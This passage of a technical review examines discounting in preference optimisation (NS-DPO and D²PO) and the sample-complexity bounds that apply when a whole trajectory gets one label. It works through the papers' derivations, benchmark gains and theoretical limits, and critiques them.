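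The test closest to preference optimisation is more convincing. Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural Bradley–Terry model on one session of a person's answers and used it to predict later answers. For people with unstable answers and unstable models, the error rate rose significantly with the number of comparisons since training, for three of the four training sessions. The rise was smaller for the other groups. Noise alone would make the predictions less accurate, but it would not make the error rate keep rising.

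The study lasted about eight days for those who finished it, and its participants had no medical role and made hypothetical choices. It provides little evidence about how opinions on chatbot answers change over a year.

### Whether the latest answer should count most

NS-DPO favours the newest labels by design. Son and colleagues acknowledge that this is a choice of objective, which treats present preferences as the most important. The deployed model then stays fixed, though its users' preferences may change again. They also note that the same loss could target any other date by discounting labels according to their distance from it.

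The kidney study shows why the newest answer isn't always the best one. Many participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have been tired and looking only at the features they cared about most, in which case their earlier, more careful answers deserve more weight. But they may instead have learned through practice what mattered to them, which would favour the later answers. Keswani and colleagues point out that researchers can't tell which explanation is right from choices alone and would have to ask people for their reasons.

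When someone is merely inconsistent, their recent comparisons are no more informative than their older ones, so discounting only reduces the effective sample size. With five sessions of 60 comparisons and γ = 0.5 per session, it falls from 300 to 169, and the error from noise grows by a third. Keswani and colleagues recommend reweighting when people change their minds, and noise-robust methods, such as that of Chowdhury and colleagues, when their answers vary at random.

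Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review psychological research that adds other reasons for caution. When two rewards are both distant, people often prefer to wait for the larger one, but switch to the smaller one once it is immediately available. Hunger or scarcity temporarily changes what they want. The wording of a question changes their answer, and choosing something can make them value it more. In each case the latest preference is real, but the person might not endorse it later.

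Kanwal and Tran also argue that AI systems shape the preferences they are supposed to learn. If the labellers have been using an earlier version of the model, their newest labels may partly reflect its influence, and age discounting gives those labels the most weight. Kanwal and Tran propose regulating this influence, with tests such as whether people endorse the change in their preferences on reflection.

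Preferences in a pooled dataset may also appear to drift because different people are answering. In the opinion test, for example, the answers change from American to German, Japanese or Brazilian without anyone changing their mind. NS-DPO then gives more weight to the country whose answers came last. If the model is to serve both countries, a developer should weight the labels by group instead of by age, which requires a record of who gave each label as well as when.

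## Discounting within a response, and the cost of length

A discount factor can also apply to the tokens within a single response. This position discounting gives later tokens less weight, whatever the date of the comparison. It shares the symbol γ with age discounting, but it changes h, the implicit reward gap between the two responses, while age discounting multiplies the whole loss on a comparison, −log σ(h), by a weight.

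If preferences are constant and the policy class contains π⋆, weights on whole comparisons, such as age weights, do not change the policy that DPO converges to. They affect only the error from label noise. Position weights change the predicted probability of each label, so even with unlimited data, the policy that predicts the labels correctly is generally not π⋆.

### DPO with temporal decay

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, start from the fact that an implicit reward is a sum over tokens. Let s_t be the log-ratio of trained to reference probability for the token at position t, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Their method, D²PO, has the loss

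L(θ) = −log σ( τ Σ_t γ^t s_t⁺ − τ Σ_t γ^t s_t⁻ ),

where the plus and minus signs mark the preferred and the rejected response. At γ = 1 this is DPO.

The derivation gives every token its own reward r_t. Let V_t be the highest discounted reward, minus the KL penalty, that a policy can expect from position t onwards. The optimal policy then satisfies

r_t = τ s_t + V_t − γ V_(t+1).

After multiplication by γ^t and summation over the response, all the values except V_0 cancel, which leaves

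Σ_t γ^t r_t = τ Σ_t γ^t s_t + V_0.

V_0 depends only on the prompt, so it drops out of a comparison just as log Z(x) does in DPO.

The last step, putting the discounted rewards into the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that labellers care less about later tokens. At γ = 0.98, token 200 has a weight of about 0.018. Shao and colleagues do not check this assumption against human judgements. Their evidence is that DPO changes a model's predictions most at early positions, and that models predict later tokens with more confidence. But ordinary DPO produces this pattern without any discount, so the pattern is weak evidence that late tokens should count for less.

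### When the decisive error comes late

When labellers judge the response as a whole and every policy is available, the loss still has an exact solution, which one can find by working backwards from the last token. The solution is the policy that maximises expected reward minus a KL penalty with strength τγ^t at position t. This result follows from the loss but is not a published theorem. With unlimited data, the discount therefore weakens the penalty on late tokens without changing their reward.

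Take two solutions to a long calculation that agree up to position t, where one has the right figure and the other a wrong one. The reference policy gives each figure half the time, the right one has a reward higher by 1, and τ = 1. At γ = 0.98, D²PO converges to these values:

| Position of the error | Weight | Probability of the right figure | Regularised regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.73 (π⋆) | 0 |
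| 20 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 0.36 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| 200 | 0.018 | 1.00 | 0.31 |

More comparisons do not reduce this regret. The policy commits too strongly to late choices, which lowers reward only when the labels favour the worse token. If noise turns a true gap of 0.1 into an estimate of −0.1, the policy picks the better token at position 200 only 0.3% of the time, compared with 48% under DPO.

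Real training usually stops long before this limit, and the model then has the opposite problem of hardly learning from a late mistake that decided the comparison. At τ = 0.1, doubling one probability and halving the other raises DPO's predicted probability of the label from 0.50 to 0.53, as in the earlier example. If the two figures are at token 200, the same update raises D²PO's prediction only to 0.5006. The first gradient step on that token is also 57 times smaller than under DPO.

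Independently written solutions differ from the first few words on. A change in log-ratio at token 10 moves the predicted label about 46 times as much as the same change at token 200. Training therefore responds first to how the solutions open, even if only the last line of the calculation determines which is correct. Chance correlations between openings and correct answers average out with enough data, but a small dataset contains many of them.

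### Benchmark gains

Shao and colleagues trained three instruction-tuned models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on prompts from UltraFeedback, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. In the main experiments, the starting model wrote five responses to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best and worst to form a pair. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. D²PO used τ = 0.1 throughout.

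| Method | Weight of token 200 | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral NeMo 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D²PO, γ = 0.95 | 0.00004 | 51.5% | 59.0% | 57.9% |
| D²PO, γ = 0.97 | 0.002 | 50.5% | 59.3% | 58.7% |
| D²PO, γ = 0.98 | 0.018 | 53.5% | 59.7% | 62.1% |
| D²PO, γ = 0.99 | 0.13 | 53.0% | 57.4% | 58.8% |
| DPO, τ = 0.1 | 1 | 47.6% | 53.4% | 53.3% |
| D²PO, γ = 1.01 | 7.3 | 38.3% | 48.1% | 48.1% |
| DPO, τ = 0.01 | 1 | 49.9% | 57.1% | 57.3% |

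The paper's headline gains for γ = 0.98 over DPO at τ = 0.1 are 5.9 to 8.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.3 to 9.7 points on Arena-Hard, a set of technical problems. Over DPO at τ = 0.01, the gains are only 2.7 to 4.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and −1.3 to 2.1 points on Arena-Hard. At γ = 1.02, training collapsed for two of the three models.

The choice of τ matters because, by default, the decay starts at the beginning of the prompt. After a prompt of 100 tokens, the first token of the response has a weight of 0.13, so τ = 0.1 acts like τ = 0.013. Part of the advantage over DPO at τ = 0.1 may therefore come from a weaker penalty overall. Starting the decay at the first token of the response still beat DPO, but by much less. The default also makes a comparison's influence depend on the length of its prompt, which the derivation does not justify.

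When trained on UltraFeedback's original responses, which other models wrote, D²PO beat DPO by 2.2 to 5.2 points on AlpacaEval 2, although IPO beat both with Llama 3. Four people compared 400 pairs of answers from the Gemma models. They preferred D²PO 67% of the time on AlpacaEval 2 and 69% on Arena-Hard, with ties counted as half a win.

The shape of the decay also affected the scores. With the Gemma model, weights that fall as a power of the position, which leaves more weight on distant tokens, raised the Arena-Hard score from 66.4% to 71.2% but lowered the AlpacaEval score from 59.7% to 57.7%. Ignoring everything after an initial stretch of tokens did worse than exponential decay on both benchmarks.

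Llama 3 solved 78.5% of the school-level word problems in GSM8K before preference training, 70.5% after DPO and 72.0% after D²PO. Accuracy fell less with D²PO than with DPO, but the training used general-purpose comparisons, so these results do not settle how discounting affects errors late in a solution. A direct test would train on pairs of solutions that share a long correct beginning and differ in one late step.

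### A bound without a sample size

Shao and colleagues also prove an upper bound on regret, measured on undiscounted reward. Let H be the length of the response in tokens, R the largest reward of a token and G = (1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ) the total weight of all tokens. The bound is

2R(H − G) + 2RG² · D,

where D is the average total variation distance between the next-token probabilities of the optimal and the learned policy. Discounting increases the first term and decreases the second.

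The number of comparisons does not appear in the bound, so the theorem gives no sample complexity. The bound is also nearly vacuous at the recommended setting. For H = 200 and γ = 0.98, the first term alone is 302R, while regret cannot exceed 400R under any policy.

Shao and colleagues infer that some γ strictly between 0 and 1 gives the smallest bound, because the two terms move in opposite directions, but if D is below 1/(2H), which is 0.0025 here, the bound is smallest at γ = 1. They also hold D fixed while γ varies, although the learned policy depends on γ. If more data bring the policy closer to the optimum, the bound is eventually smallest with no discount.

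### One label for many steps

Comparing two long responses doesn't show which step made one of them better. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, work out how much harder this makes learning. In their setting, a trajectory has H steps, each with an unobserved reward between 0 and 1, and the learner aims for a high expected total reward. It sees one number per trajectory, which equals the total reward on average.

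Their algorithm fits a reward to every step so that the sums match the labels. It then evaluates the current policy with the most pessimistic rewards and values that still fit the data, improves the policy, and repeats. If the model classes are rich enough, it reaches a regret of ε with

order C·H⁴/ε² trajectories, up to logarithms.

C is the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes a given action in a given state and how often that state and action appear together in the data. Ren and Xie also prove that some problems with C at most 2 require on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories. When the learner sees a reward after every step, the corresponding lower bound from earlier work is H³/ε². For 20 steps and a regret of 5% of the maximum total, ignoring constants, the first bound is 160,000 trajectories and the second is 8,000.

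A rough calculation explains the fourth power. Suppose there are two possible actions at each step and the data were collected by choosing between them at random. The label may be just H for a pass or 0 for a fail, so its standard deviation can be as large as H/2. With n labels, the estimated difference between the two actions at one step has an error of order H/√n. Errors at H steps add up to a regret of order H²/√n, and setting this equal to ε gives n of order H⁴/ε².

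For Bradley–Terry comparisons between trajectories, the algorithm uses the logistic loss instead of the squared loss on labels. The guarantee keeps the H⁴/ε² form, multiplied by constants that depend on the comparison model for total rewards between 0 and H. Ren and Xie treat these constants as fixed, but the constants may grow with trajectory length. For example, the total rewards of two 10-step trajectories can differ by 10, and a comparison with so large a gap provides very little information.

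For text, if the state is everything written so far, the coverage ratio for the last token is the density ratio of the entire response. A policy that makes each of 200 tokens 1.1 times as likely as in the data has a ratio of about 190 million. The polynomial bound is therefore useful only if many different beginnings lead to the same state, for example when a solution's next step depends only on the last equation.

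### Tasks that one slip can ruin

The total can be a product of the steps' successes rather than a sum, as in a proof or a long calculation, where one wrong step can make the result worthless. Ren and Xie prove that any offline learner may then need on the order of 2^H trajectories, even when C is at most 2. By their bound, guaranteeing an expected regret below 1/8 takes at least 2^(H−2) trajectories, which is 262,144 for 20 steps and about 268 million for 30.

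This is because nearly all labels are the same. If exactly one of the 2^H action sequences succeeds and the data come from random actions, almost every trajectory fails, and a failure does not identify the step that caused it. With a sum, by contrast, every label contains a little information about every step.

A language model usually does better than random guessing. If the reference policy gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time, 36% of its solutions are correct, and the learner has many successes to imitate. The exponential bound applies when the model that generated the data almost never succeeds, and avoiding the bound in that case would require labels on individual steps.

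For outcomes between these extremes, Ren and Xie define a coefficient that compares differences in step rewards with the resulting differences in outcomes. It is large when very different step rewards lead to almost the same outcomes. A second coefficient describes how much information about step rewards remains when the algorithm works backwards from later steps to earlier ones. If both coefficients are moderate and the outcome has a suitable recursive form, the number of trajectories needed grows only polynomially with H.

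### Length under a KL penalty

Ren and Xie measure regret on reward alone. For regularised regret, Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, gives bounds for problems with a discount factor γ. The effective horizon is H = 1/(1 − γ), the average number of steps if the process stops with probability 1 − γ after each one. It is 50 at γ = 0.98 and 100 at γ = 0.99. With m pairs of state and action and small ε, every method needs at least order

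mC·H³/(ε · max(ε, τ))

samples on some problems. A sample is a single step with a scalar reward and the state that follows. Without the factor H³, this is the single-step rate that Ji and colleagues found. Liu's earlier paper has the same cube for a learner that can sample any state and action at will.

A pessimistic method matches the lower bound, up to logarithmic factors, when τ is at least 1.4H and the samples are independent draws from a fixed distribution. For weaker penalties, its general guarantee scales with H⁴, improving to H³ once the data contain enough samples of every relevant state and action.

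The cubic growth in H is partly due to the choice of units. Rewards here are between 0 and 1 per step, so the total grows with H. If ε and τ are instead expressed as fractions of H, the count grows only in proportion to H, and Ren and Xie's H⁴/ε² becomes H²/ε². In these units, the matching result requires τ to be at least 1.4, whereas DPO usually uses 0.1 for the reward of a whole response. For text of fixed length, the optimal policy at τ = 1.4 makes no response more than about twice as likely as the reference policy does, so the sharpest result covers only light fine-tuning.

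Liu's problems also involve chance events between steps, such as a user's reply or a tool's output, whereas a token only extends the text. With these events, the limit on how far π⋆ can move from the reference policy no longer holds for whole trajectories, so Liu replaces it with a power law. When τ is at least of order H, an event with probability p under π⋆ has probability at least of order p^(1 + cH/τ) under the reference policy, for some constant c. Data from the reference policy are therefore always sufficient when τ is at least 1.4H, but the number of samples needed can grow faster than 1/ε. When the penalty is weak, a method that uses its estimates without pessimism can lose a constant fraction of the total reward on problems where the pessimistic method does not.

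*Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, 2026) analyses Q-learning, a simpler algorithm, for a fixed number of steps H. Q-learning goes through the recorded trajectories and corrects its value estimate for one state and action at a time. Without pessimism, it needs order e^(H(H+1)/τ) · H⁸ · mC/(τε) samples, where m is again the number of pairs of state and action. Pessimism removes the exponential and reduces H⁸ to H⁷. The exponential is prohibitive unless τ is of order H². For 50 steps and τ = 50, it is about 10²². The paper gives no lower bound, so the seventh power may come from the algorithm or the proof rather than the difficulty of the problem.

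| Analysis | Feedback | Regret includes KL penalty | Growth with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | comparisons | no | no sample count |
| Ren and Xie, sum of rewards | one scalar per trajectory | no | H⁴/ε², also necessary |
| Ren and Xie, preferences | comparisons | no | H⁴/ε² times constants that may depend on H |
| Ren and Xie, every step must succeed | one scalar per trajectory | no | at least order 2^H |
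| Liu | a scalar reward after every step | yes | H³/(ε · max(ε, τ)) necessary; sufficient for τ ≥ 1.4H |
| Hao and colleagues, pessimistic | a scalar reward after every step | yes | H⁷/(τε) |

Both bounds on regularised regret thus need a reward after every step, which a preference dataset doesn't contain. The only sample complexity result for comparison data is Ren and Xie's, and it has the slower 1/ε² rate.
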